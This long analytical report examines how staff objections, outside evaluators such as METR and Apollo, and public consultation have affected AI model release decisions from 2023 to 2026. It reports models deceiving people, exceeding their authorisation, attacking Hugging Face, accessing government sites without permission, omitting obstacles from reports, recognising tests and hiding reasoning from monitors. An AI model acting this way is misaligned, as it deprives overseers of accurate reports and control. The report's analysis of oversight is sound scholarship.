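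xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released image tools for its chatbot Grok that people on the social network X used in December 2025 and January 2026 to undress real people in photographs. The Washington Post reported that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. X restricted the tools in January, after regulators in several countries had stepped in.

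Staff at Meta and xAI each predicted a specific misuse, and it happened. Neither prediction required much technical insight, since people have misused chatbots and image tools for sexual purposes for as long as they have existed. This makes it less likely that the executives hadn't thought of the problem. They probably disagreed with the staff about how much it mattered, or thought they could fix it after launch.

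### When companies held a model back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public. Mythos had found thousands of unpatched software vulnerabilities, and the company shared a version with selected firms so they could strengthen their defences, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026).

OpenAI made a similar decision in August, delaying Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company released the model in September.

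No public report describes a staff revolt over either model. Both companies had evidence of a dangerous capability, and OpenAI also had a written threshold to compare it with. A company can hold back a model on such evidence without any internal dissent, provided that its tests work and it takes its own threshold seriously.

It is less clear whether dissent stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed it to the model's behaviour. She said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised actions, and that it "didn't quite meet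 the bar".

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives more of her explanation. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to exceed its instructions to reach a goal.

Test results seem to have caused the hold. Researchers presumably reported the results and used them in their arguments, but nobody has described an executive who wanted to launch and changed their mind because staff objected. The case is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but little evidence of what would happen if the researchers were worried and the scores looked fine.

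The timing also made it easier to hold the model back. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The day after the announcement, AI executives were due at the White House to discuss safety. The researchers might have had a harder time in the spring, when the two employees who complained about monitoring reportedly heard that the tests had to stay on schedule.

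Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's statement of 18 November gives the same basic reason for the hold. The company now also requires stronger evidence during training that a model is behaving as intended. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects this to slow its releases.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before the statement. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new version than they would have under the original plan, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1. The delay was worthwhile if the hold prevented even a modest chance of serious harm.

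It is harder to say how much safer the replacement is. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two complaints about GPT-6.1, which concerned "staying within scope and authorization" and how the model reports its work to users. According to the safety document OpenAI published with the new model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

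That omission resembles the second complaint about the model OpenAI had held back. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but outsiders can't check without comparable scores for GPT-6.1. If the scores were close, a critic could fairly ask why the problem justified a hold in September but not in November.

Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right choice about GPT-6.1 and deserves credit, but that a private company shouldn't make such choices. Events in the weeks after the hold lend his argument some support. The same company set the standard, tested the model against it, held the model back and then decided that its successor was good enough.

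### Staff who think the next models are too dangerous

In late November, the argument among OpenAI and Anthropic staff over internal-only models and further training became public. Mills (2026) broke the story in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reporting that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, though some think the problem can be fixed.

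They worry mainly about control. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them without doing what its developers want. More capable models are better at this and sometimes bypass safeguards to raise their scores. Researchers have relied on reading the model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

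If this is accurate, it weakens the kind of hold that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because that decision depended on the model doing badly in tests. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it would pass, and according to the document that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. As tests become less reliable, companies will have to rely more on the judgement of people who have worked with the model. Those people will also find it harder to prove their case, because they will be asking executives to hold back a model with good scores.

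Both companies responded to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and that to improve security it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model. It also objected to the idea of internal-only models, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, so Anthropic has a point that a company that keeps a model to itself gives up much of the benefit of launching it while keeping part of the risk. But this is a reason for more caution inside the company as well. It doesn't show that releasing the model would be safe, and a release would add the risk of misuse by customers.

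Mills doesn't say how many employees hold these views, and some of her sources on the debate work outside the two companies. She also doesn't name the models, describe a particular launch that staff opposed and executives approved, or say whether anyone used a formal channel. Inc. Russia notes that the companies keep the characteristics of these models secret, so outsiders can't independently judge the danger.

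The split between staff and leaders may also be smaller than it looks. Two days before the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until reliable means of controlling them exist. In July he and Anthropic's chief executive had signed an open letter on the pace of development with more than 1,300 staff of AI companies, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). An employee who agrees with these public statements is hardly a dissenter, and the disagreement is over whether executives will act on them. Some of Mills's sources fear that executives will put profits first, and several frontier AI employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

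Neither company has announced a general halt to releases. The day before the article came out, OpenAI brought a version of GPT-6.2 Sol, a sibling of the new Astra, to ChatGPT, though this is not one of the unreleased systems that staff were debating. Some politicians responded quickly to the article. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans "deserve to hear directly" from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

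### Which cases become public

| Case | Objection | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers recommended against launching | Google launched it as an experiment | Factual errors, no known major harm |
| Meta companion chatbots, 2024 | Child-safety staff warned about sexual conversations | Meta allowed minors to use them | A scandal, then suspended access for teenagers |
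| xAI's Grok image tools, 2025 | Safety staff warned managers, according to the Washington Post | xAI released them | Mass production of sexualised images, then restrictions |
| OpenAI's adult mode, 2025–26 | A safety executive and the outside council opposed it | OpenAI delayed it, then shelved it | OpenAI had dismissed the executive for a reason she disputes |
| OpenAI model testing, 2026 | Two employees emailed executives about monitoring | Testing went on unchanged, the employees say | The attack on Hugging Face |
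| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | None known | Anthropic limited it to selected firms | Those firms used it for defence |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | None known | OpenAI delayed it after early test evidence | Release in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers raised concerns, alongside poor test results | OpenAI held it back | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Staff of both companies fear they are unsafe | No general decision | Unresolved |

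Staff objected before the decision in six of these cases, and the company went ahead in four of them. That two-thirds share is not a reliable estimate of how often AI companies overrule objections, because journalists are much more likely to hear about a warning that executives ignored and that then came true than about one that executives accepted.

Suppose a company receives 100 correct warnings, heeds 80 and ignores 20. The press reports 16 of the ignored warnings (80%), because something went wrong and people started asking questions, but only 4 of the heeded ones (5%). Newspaper readers would then see four ignored warnings for every heeded one, the reverse of the true ratio. These numbers are invented, but even a much smaller difference in publicity would make ignored warnings look more common than they are.

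False alarms are probably even less visible. An engineer who predicts a disaster, loses the argument and turns out to be wrong has no reason to tell a reporter. But judging how useful objections are requires counting these cases. If staff objected to 80% of the launches that should have been held and to 10% of the rest, an objection would be a very good reason to pause and review the launch. If they objected to 80% of both, objections wouldn't help executives decide which launches to hold. The Meta and xAI cases fit either possibility.

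Whether objections become public also depends on whether staff are free to talk. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness, but one of their leaders, Daniel Kokotajlo, made only one specific complaint, that Microsoft had reportedly put a version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the accusations lacked detail partly because employees had signed agreements that forbade them to say more. OpenAI said it was removing some of the stricter terms. Its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the reason, may make other staff more careful about what they say.

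Other evidence of staff objections exists, but it doesn't make up for the missing cases. Some complaints reach the press without a disaster. In 2024, Futurism reported on a complaint that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. Companies also disclose some concerns themselves. OpenAI said that some of its testers had felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Resignations and open letters provide more evidence, though they often concern a company's general direction rather than a particular launch.

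The public record still shows how objections can fail. A manager can rewrite an objection, as reportedly happened at Google. Executives can answer a concern about risk with a deadline, as the two OpenAI employees say theirs did. One well-documented case of a failure is enough to show that a procedure needs to guard against it, even if nobody knows how common it is.

To find out how common such objections are, researchers would have to start from launches instead of scandals. They could list every model and major update that a company released or held in a given year, then look for written objections from before each decision. Reviewers who didn't know how the launches turned out could then judge whether each objection was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Only someone with access to internal records, such as an embedded evaluator or a regulator, could do this.

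## What has outside expert review changed before release?

Outside reviewers already see some of a company's internal records. Their influence is easier to trace than that of staff because reviewers and companies sometimes publish what the reviewers asked for and what the company did about it. Reviewers have changed safety tests, safeguards and the wording of risk reports. It is much less clear that their advice has ever led a company to hold a planned launch.

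### The terms of a review

The developer usually chooses the reviewers and decides what they may see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside review. Outside laboratories run their own tests on an early version of a model. In a methodology review, experts check how OpenAI tested the model instead of repeating the tests. Specialists such as biologists may also try realistic tasks and judge how much the model helps.

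By default, reviewers get the model that OpenAI intends to release. If the question requires it, they may get a version without safeguards, or permission to read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI offers to pay all its reviewers in money or in credits for its models, though some decline the money, and it says that payment never depends on the results.

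Reviewers sign a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI must approve what they publish. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, the contract's terms are confidential, as are a reviewer's own results from an unreleased model. OpenAI makes no general promise to answer reviewers' recommendations, though it has answered them in at least one case.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b after releasing it in August 2025, because anyone can download the model's weights. Before the release, the company retrained the model itself to test whether someone could make it give dangerous help with biology or cyberattacks. It asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method.

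The reviewers received a draft research paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's authors. According to the model card OpenAI published with the model, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

Some of these improved ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. METR (2025) explains that an earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests, so a good score on ProtocolQA might have been enough to rate a new model "High". After the review, OpenAI gave its retrained version more practice at this kind of problem and added a similar test with questions that no model could have seen before.

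OpenAI also explained why it rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI reasonably replied that this would leave a major gap. Reviewers can be wrong, so the share of recommendations a company adopts is a poor measure of how seriously it considers them.

The tallies are also rough. METR says it made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. Subtracting these from OpenAI's totals would leave the other reviewers with more urgent recommendations (six) than recommendations overall (five), so the two organisations must have counted differently.

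METR's main unresolved complaint was about the thresholds for rating a model "High". It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. Reviewers can improve a test without knowing the threshold, but they can't judge whether the result should stop the release.

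OpenAI had also kept the review's scope narrow. It accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI argues that reviewing the method was the right choice because few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such experiments. Few groups do have it, but reviewers of the method could affect the release only indirectly, if a better test produced a more worrying score. That did not happen, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below "High".

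### Government testers

Government institutes test models too, under voluntary arrangements. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user.

CAISI found two weaknesses that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI's engineers thought the weaknesses couldn't be exploited until the researchers built an attack that worked about half the time, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI then fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The outside researchers probably deserve the credit for the fix, since OpenAI's own experts had dismissed the problem. But a one-day repair is easy to agree to, so the case shows little about how OpenAI would treat a finding that required a long delay.

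OpenAI also had 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety try to get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent. Sixteen of their 110 attempts exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. VentureBeat reports that engineers used the findings to deploy fixes before launch.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing ChatGPT agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. The testers therefore don't have to finish by a launch date, but they may never have to say whether a particular model is ready.

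Both institutes tested successive versions of the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the filters' design in response, according to Burges Salmon. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for such work, helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their security, and neither includes advising a company on whether to launch.

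### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had hired it to test, Fortune (2025) reported, citing Anthropic's safety document. The version schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo opposed using it even within Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that its staff had seen much the same behaviour. It blamed most of the behaviour on a fault, still unfixed when Apollo ran its tests, that made this version too willing to follow harmful instructions. The company released a later version that May.

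If Anthropic's account is right, the company already knew about the fault and would probably have fixed it anyway, so the episode was probably not the successful veto it looks like. Some commentators criticised Anthropic for not having Apollo test the final version. They have a point, because a glaring fault can hide subtler ones until it is fixed. But Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice it could have kept confidential.

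### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report shows how an outsider can change a company's argument. Anthropic shared a draft with METR on 20 August and the last version on 26 October. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the issues in the published review were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of its original 23 objections.

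METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment relied on and asked the company to confirm them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that its monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had used a similar list before OpenAI launched GPT-5, and in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) it says that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in the test results.

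METR also asked whether any employees had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic said it had received no noncompliance reports related to sabotage risks. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. That person's account broadly matched the company's, which is mildly reassuring.

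Customers were already using the models in that report, and they were already using Claude Opus 4.6 when METR reviewed the sabotage report on it in early 2026. METR asked about more than two dozen points. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues, and it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR (2026) added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers can't have that evidence before a launch, so an earlier review might have been less favourable.

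METR also questioned how Anthropic had handled disagreement among its staff. The company's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could. But five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. The five may have misunderstood the question, but following up only with people who gave unwelcome answers tends to bias the results toward what the company wants to hear.

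METR's most critical review came in May 2026, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. It covered the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report about models that could automate research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of what it had learned since the launch, including from its own tests.

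### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can check many such claims directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One bug had left some agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it. An employee who reported the same bug in a comment on a Risk Report might have waited months for an answer.

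In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days there instead of the planned two because OpenAI agreed to extra visits. They could not query the model involved or directly access data about the infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

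In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access, and in November it announced its agreement with Apollo and three other organisations.

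Charnock and colleagues think the main benefit of having evaluators work inside a company is deeper access to sensitive information. They want evaluators to test systems directly, read internal records and talk to staff, who know things that nobody has written down and may mention concerns they have not raised with management. They warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators. OpenAI's restriction on Apollo's contact with staff therefore matters, because an employee the company has not approved may keep a complaint quiet if the company must be involved in the conversation.

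A finding also needs to reach someone who can act on it. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused to fix a weakness. Charnock and colleagues propose escalating in steps:

1. A senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, receives every finding and must oversee the company's response.
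2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. If the company still fails to act, particularly serious concerns go to a government body.

The proposal does not specify how serious a concern must be to move up a step, and it acknowledges that the government step will be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. The evaluators could not hold a release. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would have to say which recommendations it rejected and why. Evaluators who are present continuously could still escalate a concern before a launch that fell between two reports.

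### The June 2026 executive order

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models to the US government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Submission is voluntary, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The order also told security agencies and the Treasury to develop a classified process for assessing the models, so the public will not be able to check how the government judges them.

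The government soon went beyond voluntary review. About two weeks after the order, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that the flaw was too narrow to justify withdrawal, and the administration imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign users, so it removed public access worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it had blocked the flaw. Also in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations vetted by the White House, a restriction it had not planned.

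Outsiders clearly changed both companies' release decisions here, but they used political and legal power, and it is not obvious that they improved the decisions. If Amodei was right about the flaw, it may have been a mistake to take two models away from everyone for about two weeks. Officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Dean Ball, who had written much of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Amodei accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments, but he wants them to do it through mandatory outside testing with clear rules.

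### How independent are the reviewers?

Most outside experts have no such power and depend on the developer for access. A reviewer who hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a company that can decide case by case whether to commission a review may do so mainly when it expects good results.

The companies' control over publication has varied a good deal, according to METR and to Charnock and colleagues:

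| Review | Developer's control over publication | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | METR deleted one reference to an unpublished draft |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Anthropic checked it for confidential information | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | METR made one minor issue less specific |
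| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, apart from an agreed description of the work | The investigators explained how much the redactions mattered |
| Risks at four companies, 2026 | No company had a right to approve it | METR left out some context without marking each omission |

METR says that publication review did not change the conclusions of either 2025 review. But the open-weight review compared OpenAI's draft with its final paper to show how the company responded to the request for clear criteria, so the deletion left readers with less information about that response.

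METR has repeatedly criticised both companies in public, so its need for access has not silenced it. A company's veto is still a problem, because readers can't know whether it has blocked a more damaging review. Anthropic reduced this problem for Opus 4.6 by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared.

OpenAI defends its nondisclosure agreements by saying that they allow it to share sensitive information, and that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. This justifies a right to redact secrets and point out errors, but not a right to approve the whole text. METR wants to limit publication review to redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve it, though METR warned that even this project was not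 designed to provide robust accountability.

Outside reviewers may find it harder to negotiate for time than for publication rights. METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report took more than two months, and few companies will want to delay a finished model that long. They could start the review while the model is still in training, but then the reviewers may judge a version that the company never releases, as Apollo did.

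## What has asking the public changed?

Most people hear about a new model only after the company has decided to release it. When AI companies consult the public, they mostly ask about general rules, such as whether a chatbot should write erotica. Occasionally they ask what people want from an upcoming model, or let volunteers try a product early. These exercises have changed the wording of some rules, but none is known to have given participants the power to stop a release. Protest after a launch has had a more visible effect. In August 2025, angry users got OpenAI to bring back a model it had just withdrawn.

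### OpenAI's survey on model behaviour

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

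That figure is hard to interpret. The ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so its rankings might match people's views even where the Spec's text does not. But OpenAI picked prompts on which reasonable people differ, which probably lowered the agreement.

OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one procedure, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model then checked against the participants' explanations. The researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference that the automated procedure missed.

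OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI did not say how many proposals there were, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it adopted. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, one adopted change clarified that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, regardless of which politician or party it concerns.

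OpenAI did not adopt two popular ideas. Many participants wanted political answers tailored to them, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation, as Info Data's *Mille persone hanno valutato la moralità di OpenIA* (2025) explains. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but said it needed more research first.

OpenAI was right not to treat the survey as a vote. Participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone could approve of erotica without considering how the company would keep children away from it. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it made the changes they wanted.

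The history of adult mode suggests that the survey had little influence on the product. Altman announced the feature less than two months after OpenAI published the survey results. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the backlash and his defiant reply. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest during testing. OpenAI could have cited public opinion for either decision, using the survey to justify launching adult mode and the backlash to justify shelving it.

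The company has kept working on the method. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' comments into about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. They then asked 982 people, including some new participants, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons, so they predict a group's preferences much better than an individual's.

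OpenAI could use such scores before a launch, for instance by investigating any model that does much worse than its predecessor. Hitzig and colleagues present them as a diagnostic tool and warn that a higher score isn't always better, because the crowd's wishes may conflict with safety.

Staff still decide what goes into the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change and a broad group from different departments approves it. The post credits public feedback with "many changes" but doesn't list them. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, it invited comments on those values as it published them, so people were commenting on a text that OpenAI had already adopted.

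Even a rule that the public wrote in full could not stop a release under this system. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, and the company says the models it sells don't yet fully follow it. OpenAI treats a departure from the Spec as a bug to fix rather than a reason to hold the model.

### Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums

Anthropic trains its models on a constitution, a list of written principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans write an alternative by proposing principles and voting on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers from the two organisations then grouped and rewrote the popular statements by hand to make a constitution. Anthropic trained a research model on the result.

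The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. So public input did not make the model worse, a fear that might stop a company from consulting people. But the experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company said in 2024 that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

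The method also favours majorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone, including those who voted against them. The researchers left out statements that divided people, so the public had less say on contested questions.

Meta's community forums gave people more time to think. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions about chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities accepted human-like chatbots as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

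Meta chose the forum's subject and made no binding commitment to follow the results. Answers to a general question are also a poor guide to whether people would accept a specific product. Within months of the forum, Meta's child-safety staff were warning about sexual conversations between companion chatbots and minors, and someone who approves of human-like chatbots could still be appalled by that product.

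OpenAI also paid others to experiment. Its Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to *Collective Alignment*, an OpenAI event page. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, reports that the teams struggled with shifting opinions, unrepresentative participants and polarised questions. It concludes that the industry has explored such efforts but does not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

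### Asking about a particular release

Companies have very rarely consulted the public about a particular model. An early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first published only a small version because it feared misuse. Its *Better language models and their implications* set out a staged release and invited outsiders to get in touch. OpenAI published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. Critics had nine months to look for evidence of misuse or argue that the caution was excessive, but OpenAI made every decision.

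OpenAI came closer to ordinary consultation with its open-weight models of 2025. In February, Altman polled users of the social network X on whether to build a small model for phones or a larger one, and a narrow majority chose the larger. In March, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight model, published a feedback form and planned sessions with developers in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

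OpenAI asked what to build and, as with METR's review, didn't ask whether releasing the model was wise. It also consulted developers, the people most likely to want the model, since they would get a free tool. Victims of a cyberattack that used the model would be harmed without getting anything in return. When Altman postponed the release in July, he said the company needed more time for safety tests, and he didn't attribute the delay to the consultation.

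The public could conceivably take part in the release decision itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) examines each stage of AI development for places where decisions could be made collectively. One is judging whether a system has met its requirements, which is very close to deciding whether to release it. No frontier company is known to have asked the public to make that judgement.

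### Trials with volunteers

Testing with volunteer users before the general launch lets a company act on what it learns. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI promised an optional "alpha" phase before some launches, in which interested users would give direct feedback. That August, Anthropic similarly limited the initial release of an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser to 1,000 paying subscribers, because websites could trick the model with hidden instructions.

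Volunteers could in principle prevent a bad release, since a company that sees serious problems in the trial can cancel the launch. But the company decides what counts as serious, and volunteers had no vote in either of these trials.

Small trials also miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one such case, yet a launch to 100 million people would harm 10,000. A trial would need about 30,000 volunteers to have a 95% chance of including a case, and someone would still have to recognise that the chatbot caused the harm.

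Enthusiasts who sign up for early access are probably less vulnerable than average, and trials limited to paying adults leave out children. Volunteers are therefore much better at finding common annoyances than at revealing how a model affects a lonely fifteen-year-old.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around the older model, and others thought of it as a friend. Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and it was back within a week. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o and said the company would give plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

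The users had no formal power, but many were paying customers, and their demand was easy to meet because OpenAI still had the model. Neither advantage would help someone protesting against a launch that they thought endangered strangers.

It is less obvious that the protest improved the decision. Withdrawing the model overnight was needlessly harsh on people who relied on it, and the protest corrected that mistake. But three days before the launch, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If a model makes some people dependent on it, their distress at losing it is partly evidence of that harm. It was not clear from the protest how much of the anger came from dependency and how much from ordinary inconvenience.

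Later in August, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. The lawsuit came after the reversal, so it is weak evidence about whether the decision was reasonable when OpenAI made it. But OpenAI had already warned about dependency by then. Bringing the model back only until a fixed date, with extra protection for vulnerable users, would have answered the legitimate complaints at less risk.

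OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because users on the free plan couldn't choose it. Still, a small group can produce many complaints, and a company that responds to the volume of complaints will tend to serve its most attached customers.

### What comments do to US regulations

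US federal agencies have consulted the public for much longer. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and explain the final version. Commenters have no veto, but courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection, which gives agencies a strong reason to read the comments.

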